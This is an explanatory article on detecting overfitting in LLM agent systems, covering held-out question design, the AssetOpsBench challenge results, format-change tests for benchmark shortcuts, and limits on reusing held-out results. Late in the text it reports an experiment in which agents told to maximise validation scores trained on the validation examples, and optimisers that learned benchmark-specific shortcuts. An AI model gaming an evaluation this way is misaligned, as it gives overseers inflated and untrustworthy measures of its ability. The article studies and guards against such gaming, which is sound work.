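# Checking LLM agent systems for overfitting with development and held-out questions, and reading changes in hallucination rate

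## What a comparison of development and held-out questions tests

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) completes a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, such as querying a database or running code. Developers usually improve an agent by running it on a set of questions, looking at where it failed, changing something and running it again. After enough rounds, the agent may do well on those questions without having become any better at the task, which is called overfitting. The usual check is to run the finished agent on held-out questions, which played no part in its development, and compare the two sets of scores.

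An agent may score lower on held-out questions than on development questions because it overfitted, or only because the held-out questions are harder. If the scores are equal, the agent may not have overfitted, or the held-out questions may have been easy enough to offset the effect of overfitting. Many comparisons also include a hallucination rate, the share of attempts that a grader flags as containing content the available data do not support. This rate can fall for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

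### The system, the questions and the score

Such a check measures an *agent system*, which is a language model together with its *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which the model acts. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stresses that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating both at once. Changing the harness alone can change a score substantially. In *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark of 141 questions about the upkeep of industrial equipment, the model Llama 4 Maverick completed 27% of the tasks when it worked alone, with every tool described in a single prompt, and did roughly twice as well when a supervising agent could pass work to four specialist agents.

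A *run* is one attempt by one system at one question. A language model's output varies between attempts, so a system may pass a question once and fail it the next time. Evaluators therefore often run each question several times. Code can grade a run when success means passing a test or producing an exact number. When the answer is free text, evaluators often use an *LLM judge*, another language model that is given the question, a description of the expected answer and a record of the agent's actions, and returns a verdict. Anthropic recommends LLM judges for open-ended tasks but warns that they need calibration against human graders.

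The *development set* consists of the questions whose results guided changes to the system. The *held-out set* consists of questions whose results played no part in building or choosing the system. These definitions depend on the use of results, not on whether anyone read the questions, because a developer who sees only a question's score after each change can still tune the system to that question. The *performance gap* is the system's score on the development set minus its score on the held-out set, so a positive gap means that the system did worse on the held-out questions.

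### How a system overfits while its weights stay fixed

In most of machine learning, overfitting happens when training adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until they fit accidental features of the training examples. An agent system can overfit even when the model's weights don't change, because people and automatic optimisers keep revising the rest of the system.

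In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) considered overfitting in agents a much more serious problem than the leakage of test questions into a model's training data, because a developer can write knowledge of the questions directly into the agent. Their extreme example is a lookup table of stored answers, which could score 100% on many agent benchmarks but would be useless for anything else.

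Their real case, STeP, is less extreme. It was then the top-ranked agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. Its developers had written fixed procedures for specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, to open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, the agent added a set ending to the web address. This stops working if the site changes its addresses, and it doesn't help on sites the developers never saw. STeP scored 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent, but WebArena had no held-out tasks to test how much of that lead it would keep elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. STeP's developers had set out to build procedures for tasks known in advance, which is a reasonable aim, but their score does not measure how well the agent handles the web in general.

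An optimiser can produce the same effect without anyone writing a rule. In the same study, the researchers also had software search over the worked examples in an agent's prompt, the number of those examples and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's output is), then keep the most accurate of the promising combinations. They tuned on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and measured the results on 200 others. Because this kind of search keeps whatever scores highest, part of the winning score may come from luck or peculiarities of the 100 tuning questions, an advantage the winning combination doesn't have on the other 200.

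Even when an improvement is sensible, its size can be uncertain. *AssetOpsBench* examined 881 records of agents at work and found that in around 10% of cases an agent needed clarification but failed to ask for it. After the harness was changed to let specialist agents put questions to the supervising agent, Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%. A feature this general probably helps on other questions too. But the seven-point rise was measured by rerunning the benchmark whose failures had suggested the change, so it is a gain on the development set, and how much of it would carry over to held-out questions is unknown.

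In all of these cases, a developer who keeps every change that raises the development score will keep some that help with the task generally, some that help only with the development questions, and some that had no effect but were tested on a lucky batch of runs. Only changes that also work on other questions of the same kind can be expected to raise the held-out score, which is why comparing the two scores is informative.

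### The AssetOpsBench challenge

One competition's published results are detailed enough for outsiders to check its conclusions. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that ran from September to November 2025 in connection with CODS, a data-science conference in India. Teams submitted agents for industrial maintenance, and 234 submissions ran to completion. The agents had to fetch sensor readings from chillers (large cooling machines), work out which faults a given sensor can detect, and search years of repair records.

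Every submission used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B, so the teams competed only on part of the harness. In the planning track, they could edit the prompt and code that turn a question into a plan, while the organisers fixed the code that executes the plan. In the execution track, teams could edit the execution code, while the organisers fixed the planning prompt and code. Any overfitting must therefore have come from prompts and code, or from the choice among submissions.

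The organisers used 11 development questions and 11 held-out questions, and each held-out question was a counterpart to a development question. Each set had three questions on work orders, which are records of maintenance jobs, and two in each of four other categories: sensor data, links between faults and sensors, time-series forecasting, and tasks that combine several specialist agents.

Teams never saw the wording of either set, but they did see results. *AssetOpsBench-Live* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition platform as a loop in which a team submits code, receives scores and a grouped list of its agent's failures, makes targeted changes and submits again. The feedback identified each question by a number that stayed the same across submissions, so a team could learn that its agent kept failing question 10 and work on that without knowing what the question was.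 The 11 questions were therefore a development set in the full sense, even though they were secret.

An LLM judge marked each run yes or no on six metrics. In the retrospective, Patel and colleagues average these marks over about 244 runs per development question and 35 per held-out question, or 2,675 and 385 runs in total. Their table lists 16,050 and 2,310 "runs" because it counts each of the six marks separately. The last column below is the performance gap, calculated from their two means.

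| Metric | What a "yes" means | Development | Held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The agent did the whole task | 0.433 | 0.470 | −0.037 |
| Data retrieval | It fetched the correct values | 0.464 | 0.501 | −0.037 |
| Result verification | It checked its output against known constraints | 0.449 | 0.465 | −0.016 |
| Sequence | It used its tools in the right order | 0.631 | 0.621 | +0.010 |
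| Clarity | Its answer was coherent and justified | 0.638 | 0.652 | −0.014 |
| Hallucination | It made up content not found in the data | 0.437 | 0.330 | +0.107 |

For the first five metrics, a negative gap means the systems did better on the held-out questions. Hallucination is the only metric where lower is better, so its positive gap also means the systems did better on the held-out questions.

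To rank questions by difficulty, Patel and colleagues also combine the six metrics into a composite score:

composite = (task completion + retrieval + verification + sequence + clarity) / 5 − hallucination rate

The score runs from −1, for a system that fails every question and hallucinates every time, to 1, for a system that passes every question and never hallucinates. A system that fails every question without hallucinating gets 0, which ranks it above one that passes some questions but hallucinates more often than it passes.

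Applied to the phase means, the formula gives 0.086 for the development questions and 0.212 for the held-out questions. The fall in the hallucination rate accounts for 0.107 of that 0.126 rise, or about 85%, and the other five metrics hardly change. Any apparent improvement therefore comes mostly from the metric that is hardest to interpret.

### The conclusion and what it depends on

Patel and colleagues take these figures as "evidence that the agent system has not overfit to the development questions". They reason that overfitting would have made performance worse on the held-out questions, and it was slightly better. They write that it was better on every metric where higher is better, which is a minor error, since their table shows that sequence correctness fell from 0.631 to 0.621. A fall of one percentage point would not by itself suggest overfitting, but rises of one or two points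 on verification and clarity are equally weak evidence against it.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, gives a much less reassuring reading of the same competition, citing it as evidence that agent rankings do not carry over to new questions. It compares the teams' public leaderboard scores, which came from the development questions, with their scores in the hidden phase. In the planning track, hidden scores averaged 11.3 points (out of 100) below public scores. The order of the 20 teams held up moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the plausible range ran from −0.64 to +0.45, and the paper calls this result only suggestive.

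Both readings can be arithmetically right because the leaderboard comparison follows selected entries from one phase to the other, while the phase means pool runs from a different mix of submissions in each phase. The readings also partly concern different things. A comparison of means tests whether performance fell overall, while a rank correlation tests whether the teams that led on the development questions still led on the held-out ones. In the execution track, the average score dropped by only 1.4 points, from 54.55 to 53.15, but the teams' public ranking did not detectably predict their hidden ranking. A near-zero gap between the means is therefore weak support for picking a system because it topped the development results.

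Even as a statement about averages, the no-overfitting conclusion needs more than the table. For a metric where higher is better, the observed gap is a sum of several parts:

observed gap = overfitting + difference in difficulty + difference in systems + chance

Here "overfitting" means everything that tuning and selection added on the development questions alone. The difference in difficulty is positive if the development questions were easier, and the difference in systems is positive if the systems that ran on them were better. A gap of about zero implies no overfitting only if the last three parts are small, or if someone has estimated and subtracted them. Task completion, for example, has a gap of −0.037. If the held-out questions were ten percentage points easier and nothing else differed, that gap would hide overfitting of 0.063, because the easier questions would more than offset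 it. The phase means aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

To judge whether the AssetOpsBench agents overfitted, we need to know whether the same systems answered both sets of questions, and whether the 11 held-out questions were as hard as the 11 development questions and different enough from them to expose tuning. With so few questions, we also need to know whether a gap of this size, in either direction, could be an accident of which ones the organisers chose. The fall in hallucination rate from 0.437 to 0.330 could mean that the agents became more truthful, that they met questions that gave them less occasion to invent things, or that they answered less often.

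## Choosing held-out questions

Held-out questions can reveal overfitting only to something that differs between them and the development questions. Suppose a developer adds a line to an agent's prompt explaining how one plant labels the sensors on its sixth chiller. The line helps on every question about that chiller, including questions the developer has never seen. If the held-out questions are also about that chiller, the line raises the held-out score too and looks like a general improvement. If they are about a pump at another plant, the line doesn't help. Both results are valid, but the first measures how well the agent handles new questions about a familiar machine, and the second measures how well it handles an unfamiliar one.

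### What each kind of held-out question can expose

Held-out questions can differ from the development questions in several ways, listed here roughly from near to far.

| What differs | Example for a maintenance agent | Overfitting it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | The same request for a chiller's 2017 work orders, phrased differently | Rules that depend on a particular phrase |
| The question, on the same material | The same chiller's work orders for 2019 | Stored answers, and steps written for one question |
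| The topic | Work orders for pumps at another plant | Knowledge of particular machines, files or sites |
| The task family | Scheduling technicians | Procedures that suit only one kind of task |
| The benchmark's format, with the same questions | A database that returns its fields in a different order | Reliance on how this benchmark happens to present information |

A question on a new topic normally has new wording and a new answer too, so a distant held-out set exposes most of the overfitting that a near one would. But if the score drops, the evaluator can't tell which of these changes caused it. A distant set can also penalise an agent for failing at tasks it wasn't built to do. For example, an agent built to retrieve work orders may fail at scheduling technicians because it has no scheduling tool.

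Changing the format while keeping the same questions can expose a habit that works on every question in the benchmark, old or new, but fails outside it. It would not expose stored answers, because an agent that had them would still pass.

### Matching the questions to the claim

How different the held-out questions should be depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Kapoor and colleagues proposed this as a principle in 2024: the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out set should differ from the questions its developers worked with. They distinguish four levels of generality:

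- For one fixed kind of question, such as US grade-school maths problems, new questions of the same kind are enough.
- For one task under changing conditions, such as booking flights, the held-out set needs conditions the developers haven't met, such as a redesigned website.
- For a whole domain, such as using the web, it needs different tasks.
- For a fully general agent, it needs different domains.

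Machine-learning researchers have traditionally stopped at the first two levels, because a model such as a spam filter has only one task. People expect an LLM agent to take on tasks that nobody specified in advance, so new examples of old tasks are no longer enough to test it.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked 17 agent benchmarks against this principle and found that only five had a suitable held-out set, even counting those whose developers had only said they intended to create one. Three of the six benchmarks for a single task under changing conditions passed, compared with one of the eight for a whole domain and neither of the two fully general ones. Seven of the 17 had no held-out set and no sign of one planned. The survey describes benchmarks as of mid-2024, and some may have improved since.

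In many cases, Kapoor and colleagues had to guess which level of generality the benchmark developers had in mind. WebArena, the benchmark on which the STeP agent's fixed procedures did so well, should have included sites that change over time if it was meant to test specific website tasks, or unfamiliar sites and tasks if it was meant to test web use in general. It had neither, so its leaderboard could not support claims about either ability. Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark developers responsible for this, because designing one benchmark that resists shortcuts is much easier than inspecting every agent for them.

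### How close the AssetOpsBench pairs are

Patel and colleagues explain that the matched question pairs in the AssetOpsBench challenge test whether agents can handle new phrasings of the same task or have only memorised particular wordings. But teams saw only results, never the wordings, so they were more likely to learn from the feedback how to handle the challenge's particular machines, tools and kinds of request. Most of these stay the same within each pair.

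To measure how close the questions are, Patel and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a model that converts a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors *u* and *v*:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Identical sentences score 1. The 11 pairs average 0.83 and range from 0.555 to 0.984. The table shows five of the pairs, with their wording shortened, and the share of runs in which the agent completed the task.

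| Development question | Held-out question | Similarity | Completed (development → held-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q405: summarise events on unit CWC04009 in June 2020 | Q410: the same for the first week of June 2020 | 0.984 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Q8: download Chiller 6's tonnage data for the last week of 2020 | Q11: download all its sensor data for the last week of April 2020 | 0.868 | 0.225 → 0.743 |
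| Q5: retrieve metadata for Chiller 6 | Q7: download metadata for Chiller 3 | 0.797 | 0.811 → 0.857 |
| Q203: are any forecasting models supported? | Q201: what types of time-series analysis are supported? | 0.617 | 0.791 → 0.000 |
| Q204: is the TTM model supported? | Q205: is the LSTM model supported? | 0.555 | 0.807 → 0.743 |

Q405 and Q410 differ mainly in time span, a month versus a week. An agent that had learned a procedure for the first could use it unchanged on the second, so this pair can reveal little beyond whether the agent stored an answer.

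A low similarity score doesn't guarantee a demanding test either. Patel and colleagues describe the two forecasting pairs, which have the lowest scores, as the hardest test of generalisation. That is plausible for Q203 and Q201, because the development question needs only a yes or no and the held-out question needs a list. But Q204 and Q205 are the same question about two different models. Their score is low because Sentence-BERT produces dissimilar embeddings for "Tiny Time Mixture" and "LSTM", even though the agent has to do the same lookup for both. Embedding similarity helps catch near-duplicates, but someone still has to read the questions to see what an agent would need to know or do differently.

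None of the published held-out questions names a type of equipment that is absent from the development set, although the retrospective's main text says they come from "unseen asset classes", meaning new types of equipment. Nine of the 11 held-out questions name a piece of equipment, and eight of those nine name a machine that also appears in the development set. The ninth, Q7, asks about Chiller 3, which is a new machine but still a chiller. In each set, four questions ask about the failure modes of Chiller 6.

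If a team had tuned its agent to the quirks of Chiller 6, that tuning would have helped on most of the held-out questions about equipment. The conclusion that the agents did not overfit therefore applies, at most, to new questions about the same machines. It gives no evidence about pumps, turbines, or even chillers at another site.

### How gains shrink on less similar tasks

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) shows how much the choice of held-out tasks can matter. The study tested agents on 36 long tasks in four families. In each task, the agent has two to twelve hours to improve software that works but is deliberately mediocre. An automatic checker then scores the result from 0 to 1.

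The researchers had one model, Claude Opus 4.8, revise the harness around another, LongCat-2.0. Over four rounds, it looked at how the agent behaved on three tasks from a family called System Optimization and edited the harness's instructions and some small scripts that run alongside it. Li and colleagues then froze the new harness and compared it with the original, averaging three runs per task:

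- On the three tuning tasks, the score rose by 0.12.
- On the other System Optimization tasks, it rose by 0.06.
- On System Optimization tasks with a different model, GPT-5.5, it rose by 0.03.
- On the unrelated families, there was no clear gain.

An evaluator could accurately report any of these results, but each supports only a claim as broad as the set of questions it came from. Someone who wants to use LongCat-2.0 for system optimisation should expect about 0.06. The 0.12 is too optimistic, and the result on unrelated families isn't relevant to that use.

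Most developers would probably have called the new harness general, since nothing in it looked specific to the three tasks. Its instructions were to work out what the checker rewards, to try a larger change when progress stalls, and to restore the agent's best version before finishing. The lack of a clear gain on other families suggests that reading a harness is a poor substitute for testing it on other tasks. The sizes of the effects are less certain, because three tuning tasks are very few and some of the drop from 0.12 to 0.06 may be luck. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and expect that broader gains would require tuning on a more varied set of tasks.

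### Shared shortcuts

Even when held-out questions differ from the development questions, they may come from the same benchmark and use the same format. Both sets may then contain a *shared shortcut*, which is a pattern in the benchmark that isn't part of the task. For example, if the correct answer in a multiple-choice test is usually option C, an agent that favours C will also do well on new questions from that test. Shuffling the options would expose this habit.

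*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how automatic harness optimisation picks up such shortcuts. Its main example is OfficeQA, a benchmark of 246 questions about 697 US Treasury documents. A numerical scale, such as millions, is mentioned in 58.1% of the questions. In the text version of the documents, units usually appear on a separate line, such as "In thousands of dollars", and 95.2% of these lines come directly before a table. An optimiser could therefore write a rule telling the agent to read a table's unit from the line above it. The rule would work just as well on held-out questions, because they use documents with the same layout, but it could fail on documents that put the unit in a column heading or a footnote.

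Not every adaptation to a benchmark is a shortcut. An instruction to keep track of the unit of every number also came from working on OfficeQA, but anyone answering these questions has to do that, whatever the layout. Zhu and colleagues count an adaptation as a shortcut if the agent relies on something that happens to be true of this release rather than on something the task requires.

To detect a shared shortcut, they keep the questions, answers, evidence and scoring the same and change only the format. They then measure how much of the benefit of tuning disappears:

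gain = score with the tuned harness − score with the initial harness

loss of gain = gain in the original format − gain in the changed format

They compare gains rather than raw scores because a new format may make the task harder for any agent. If both harnesses' scores drop by ten points, the gain is unchanged.

The clearest evidence comes from Syn-Ledger, an artificial benchmark in which Zhu and colleagues deliberately planted shortcuts. Each task asks for a calculation from two of twelve documents. In the original version, the two useful documents tend to have short filenames, appear early in search results and share other superficial features. In the neutral version, these features don't indicate which documents are useful. Before any tuning, the initial harness scored 81.9% on the original version and 15.2% on the neutral one. HarnessEvolve, an existing optimisation method, then produced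 a harness that beat the initial one by 11.7 points on the original version but by only 3.0 on the neutral version. The researchers measured both gains on 208 tasks that they had not used for tuning. An ordinary held-out test, drawn from the original version, would therefore have shown the full 11.7-point gain, even though about three-quarters of it depended on the planted clues.

On real benchmarks, nobody knows the shortcuts in advance. Zhu and colleagues' method, CHASE, has one language model improve the harness while another looks for format changes that remove the improvement. If a format change also removes the improvement on fresh questions, later versions of the harness must keep their gains with that change applied.

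On OfficeQA, the first revised harness scored 8.16 points higher than the one it replaced on the 49 questions used for tuning. After a format change, it scored 5.10 points lower. On 24 fresh questions, the gain fell by 14 points.

The format change that Zhu and colleagues ran renamed a field in the search results, nested it inside another field and added a label saying that the text came before the table, but it did not move any units. When they later moved the units and notes as well, the harness's score did not change any further. The experiment shows that the harness was sensitive to the format of its search results, but not why. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that it had been doing something like looking for units above tables. Whether relying on the format counts as a shortcut depends on where the agent will be used. If the real search tool guarantees its field names, relying on them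 is reasonable, as Zhu and colleagues accept.

They also tested coding agents on 21 held-out tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, a benchmark in which agents fix issues in software projects. The format change put tags around the issue description and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output.

| Harness | Gain in original format | Gain in changed format | Loss of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessEvolve | 8.57 points | 3.81 points | 4.76 points |
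| CHASE | 11.43 points | 10.48 points | 0.95 points |

Each harness attempted the 21 tasks five times in each format, for 105 runs per format, so these percentages rest on small counts. HarnessEvolve's lead over the initial harness fell from nine successful runs to four, and CHASE's fell from twelve to eleven. The confidence intervals for the difference in score between the two methods include zero. Although the tasks were new to both methods, CHASE had an advantage because its search had already found this format change and required the final harness to withstand it, while HarnessEvolve had never encountered it.

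A fairer test of CHASE uses a format change that wasn't part of its search. Zhu and colleagues ran such a test on OfficeQA by reversing the order of table columns. The final CHASE harness scored 0.88 points higher than the initial one in the original format, but the two scored the same with reversed columns. A lead that small could easily be due to chance, so this doesn't show that CHASE fails on new formats, but it gives no evidence that resistance to one format change carries over to another.

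### Building the held-out set

The evaluator should first write down the claim in a sentence, including what it is meant to generalise over. "This agent can answer maintenance questions about chillers it was not tuned on" requires held-out chillers, while the AssetOpsBench pairs would suit "This agent can answer new questions about our chillers" fairly well, since that claim doesn't require held-out chillers. If the claim covers other software or other document layouts, the evaluator also needs at least one changed format, after checking that every question still has the same answer and that the agent can still find the evidence.

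The next step is to group related questions before splitting them. A random split often puts questions about the same document in both the development and held-out sets, so anything the developer learns about the document helps with both. A *topic-disjoint* split avoids this by keeping all questions on a topic in the same set, as in the study of a research agent described under "Tracing a performance gap to its cause". Topics can be machines, customers, websites or source documents, depending on the claim being tested.

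Zhu and colleagues grouped OfficeQA questions that shared source files, which turned 246 questions into 100 groups. They used the tuning groups only for tuning and the final test groups only for the final test. For some intermediate checks, they mixed questions from familiar and unfamiliar groups to see whether an effect extended beyond the documents where they had found it.

Grouping also reveals duplicates within a set. In the AssetOpsBench held-out set, Q107 and Q605 both ask which Chiller 6 failure modes temperature sensors can detect, and differ in little more than the words "at MAIN site". Agents completed each in 65.7% of runs. Q108 and Q606 are near-duplicates in the same way, with completion rates of 77.1% and 74.3%. The 11 questions therefore provide about as much information as nine.

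The two sets should then match in category and difficulty, except where the claim requires them to differ. The AssetOpsBench organisers matched the categories exactly, but the completion rates in the table of pairs differ greatly between Q8 and Q11, and between Q203 and Q201. Different submissions ran in the two phases, so these rates are only a rough guide to difficulty, but the change in submissions alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

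The number of tokens (pieces of text) that agents send to the model is a poor check on a question's difficulty. Patel and colleagues found no significant difference in this number between the sets and took this as a sign that the sets made comparable computational demands, but they also note that token use does not reliably predict success. Q201 used the fewest tokens of all 22 questions, and no agent completed it.

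It is safer to try all the candidate questions on a system that nobody has tuned to them before assigning them to sets. If the questions come in pairs, tossing a coin to choose the development question in each pair prevents the organisers from unintentionally putting the easier ones in the same set. With only 11 pairs, the split can still be uneven, but this will be due to chance rather than someone's judgement. A topic-disjoint split requires assigning whole topics at random, and a small benchmark may have too few topics to balance every category.

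The last step is to finalize the questions, the grading rules, the systems to be tested and the method of analysis before anyone sees a held-out result. Zhu and colleagues opened their final 76 OfficeQA questions only after finalizing the harnesses, the format changes and the analysis code. From then on, nobody should drop a question because its result looks odd, unless the same check for faulty questions applies to both the development and held-out sets. The questions also become less truly held out each time a result influences another change to the system, as the next section discusses.

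Keeping a question set secret protects it only if the questions were not already public. The AssetOpsBench organisers drew their 11 development questions from the benchmark's 141 published ones, so teams could study all 141 even without knowing which 11 were used. The held-out questions have identification numbers from the same question bank, so an evaluator would need to check that none of them had been published before relying on their secrecy.

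## Limiting how often held-out results guide development

The held-out results of the AssetOpsBench challenge are now public for each question. Suppose a developer reads that no agent completed Q201, the question about types of time-series analysis. The developer adds a tool that lists the supported analyses and reruns an agent on the same 11 questions. If the agent now completes Q201, its score rises by nine percentage points. But Q201 has become a development question for this developer, because its earlier result prompted the change.

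Held-out results can guide development even when a developer looks only at total scores. A developer who tries ten prompts on the held-out set and keeps the best one has used the set's results to build the system, and so has one who stops tuning when the held-out score begins to fall.

### Separate sets for diagnosing, choosing and reporting

Developers need results in order to diagnose failures, to choose between versions and to report how good the chosen version is. These uses call for different amounts of feedback, so it helps to have a separate set of questions for each:

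- The *working set* is for diagnosis. Developers can read its questions, answers and records of the agent's actions as often as they like.
- The *validation set* is for choosing between versions. Developers see scores, or something less detailed, but not the reasons for failures.
- The *final set* is for reporting. Developers run the chosen version on it once, after they have made every other decision.

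The working and validation sets both belong to the development set, and only the final set is held out.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026) used three such sets in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* to study a program that rewrites prompts. GPT-5 revised a smaller model's prompt using that model's failures on the working set, and in most runs the program kept the revision with the highest validation accuracy. From the second round on, GPT-5's input also showed which validation answers had changed, so the validation set was partly used for diagnosis too. Over the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions but 5.2 points on the final ones, so reporting the validation result would have overstated the gain by about half.

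In a separate trial on 64 questions about hearsay evidence, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when GPT-5 never saw those questions, and to 95.3% when it received them as feedback.

Published studies don't always keep development and held-out questions separate. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier studies of automatic harness optimisation for searching with test cases from the benchmark they also used for their final scores.

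### How far a score can be from the true value

Even a held-out set that nobody has reused gives an imperfect score, because it contains only a sample of the possible questions. A system's *true value* is the average score it would get over all questions of the same kind. If one system answers *n* independent questions, each scored between 0 and 1, the chance that its observed score differs from its true value by more than *e* is at most 2exp(−2ne²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

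Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the version for a fixed list of *M* candidates. The chance that at least one score misses by more than *e* is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2M exp(−2ne²). Setting this equal to *d* and solving for *e* gives the margin within which all *M* scores lie, with probability at least 1 − d:

e = √( ln(2M/d) / (2n) )

At d = 0.05, the margins are:

| Questions | 1 candidate | 50 candidates |
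|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41 points | 59 points |
| 500 | 6 points | 9 points |
| 5,000 | 2 points | 3 points |

An agent that completes five of 11 questions could therefore have a true completion rate between about 5% and 86%. The margin of error depends much more on the number of questions than on the number of candidates. Going from one candidate to 50 widens it by less than 50%, while quadrupling the number of questions halves it.

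The questions also have to be independent. If near-duplicates reduce the 11 held-out AssetOpsBench questions to the equivalent of nine independent ones, the margin for one candidate grows to 45 points. These margins are worst-case, and the standard errors discussed later are usually smaller. When a developer picks the highest of 50 scores, that score is probably partly due to luck, so the candidate's true value is more likely to be below it than above it.

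### Why adaptive choice requires a different count

The formula assumes that the list of candidates is fixed before anyone sees results. Developers break this assumption when they base each new version on the last one's results, and the new version's score can then differ from its true value by more than the formula allows.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how large the resulting error can be. They generated 20,000 examples with random labels, so that no classifier could beat 50% accuracy on new ones, and split them equally into a training set and a held-out set. A simulated analyst searched 10,000 random features for those that correlated with the label in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set. With 10,000 held-out examples, the formula would allow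 an error of only three percentage points for a fixed list of a million candidates. The error was 13 points because the analyst had already used the held-out set to help select all 500 features.

The formula can still work if M counts every candidate that the feedback could have led to. Suppose a developer hears only "better" or "not better" after each submission. Three replies can form eight histories, and each history would lead this developer to a particular fourth version. In principle, the developer could write down all eight versions before seeing any result, so they form a fixed list and the formula applies with M = 8. Dwork and colleagues explain that *k* bits of feedback allow up to 2^k histories.

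Detailed feedback makes the number of possible feedback histories grow very quickly. AssetOpsBench teams could see which of the 11 development questions their agent had failed, so each submission had 2,048 possible results. Two submissions had more than four million possible histories.

### The ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt proposed the *ladder mechanism* to limit what contestants in machine-learning competitions can learn from a leaderboard. The simplest version comes from Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, and works like this:

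1. The organiser sets a maximum number of submissions and a maximum number of improvements.
2. The developer submits a candidate, and the organiser scores it privately on the validation set.
3. If the candidate beats the best score so far, it becomes the new best and the organiser replies "improved". Otherwise, the reply is "not improved". The first candidate always counts as an improvement.
4. The developer uses the reply to decide what to submit next.
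5. The process stops when it reaches either maximum.

Histories differ only in which submissions were improvements. With at most 50 submissions, there are about 14 million possible histories up to the seventh improvement, because the first submission always counts as an improvement and the other six can be chosen from the remaining 49 in C(49, 6) ways. Bertran and colleagues use this number as M and divide *d* equally among the seven possible improvements. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin is 2.4 points for the first candidate and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. It grows so little because the formula uses the logarithm of M.

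The ladder can't make up for a shortage of questions, though. The same calculation gives a margin of 15 points for 500 questions. For 11 questions the margin is 100 points, which is too wide to rule out any value.

Blum and Hardt's original ladder returns a little more than one bit. The contestant sees a candidate's rounded score if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise sees the previous best score. Blum and Hardt tested a variant that sets its own margin. In their simulation, a contestant submitted random guesses at 4,000 yes/no labels, kept the luckier ones and combined them by majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard scored the combined guess much better than chance, although it did no better than chance on other labels. The ladder's estimate stayed close to the guess's true score. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, the ladder ranked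 them almost exactly as the ordinary leaderboard had, so its protection against cheating barely reduced the ranking's accuracy.

The protection weakens if one developer can collect replies through several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for this case, but the number of examples it requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams that share their results create a similar problem.

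An agent's score can vary between runs, so a developer can resubmit an unchanged agent until a lucky run earns an "improved" result. Mitra and Mahmud ran the same prompt twice on 30 maths problems, and the model solved four the first time and three the second. An organiser should therefore count every rerun as a submission.

The ladder also accepts any candidate with a higher score, even if the difference is luck. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often a similar rule accepts changes that don't help. A language model proposed changes to a classifier over 200 rounds, and in each round the rule accepted whichever proposal improved the score most on the same 2,000 examples. Across 30 such searches, 75 of the accepted changes, about a fifth, brought no improvement on 50,000 fresh examples.

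REUSE, the method the paper proposes, reveals only which change it accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. It accepted no false improvements, but its final classifier was 7.02 points better than the starting one, compared with 7.04 for the simpler rule. The simpler rule's false acceptances made the record of progress less reliable but did little harm to the final classifier.

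### How much harm ordinary reuse does

Bertran and colleagues looked for overfitting in AI agents that do machine-learning research. On eight datasets, for tasks such as image classification and language modelling, an agent based on Claude Opus repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and received its validation score. Some runs lasted several hundred iterations. Scores on a separate final set rose along with the validation scores, with no sign of overfitting.

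Their explanation is that a successful strategy can usually be described in a few words, such as a type of network and some settings, so it can't contain much information about individual validation examples. To test this, they had another agent compress each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent received only this prompt, the training data and some starter code, and tried to reproduce the result. For 38 of the 41 strategies, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original validation score or beat it. With an empty prompt, a fresh agent did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the later improvements depended on the information in the short prompts.

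They also repeated the search with the one-bit ladder instead of numerical scores. Performance on the final set was as good or slightly better for all eight datasets, which suggests the agents had made little use of the exact scores.

In a third experiment, Bertran and colleagues tried to cause overfitting. They told the agents to maximise validation performance at all costs, gave them the validation examples themselves and, on some tasks, made the validation set much smaller. The agents responded by training on the validation examples. Of 102 models, 38 did more than 10% better on validation than on the final set. (This is a relative difference, such as 88% accuracy against 79%.)

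A fresh agent with a 128-token prompt then tried to reproduce each model, and the researchers counted a shortfall of more than 5% as a warning. The test flagged all 38 overfitted models (100% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged six of the other 64 (91% specificity). It works on blatant overfitting, but the experiment wasn't designed to cover subtler kinds.

The reassuring results on ordinary reuse come from validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples and from one language-modelling task with five million tokens of validation text. Most agent benchmarks are far smaller. The agents in the ordinary runs also saw only scores, while people who build agents usually read individual failures and write instructions to fix them.

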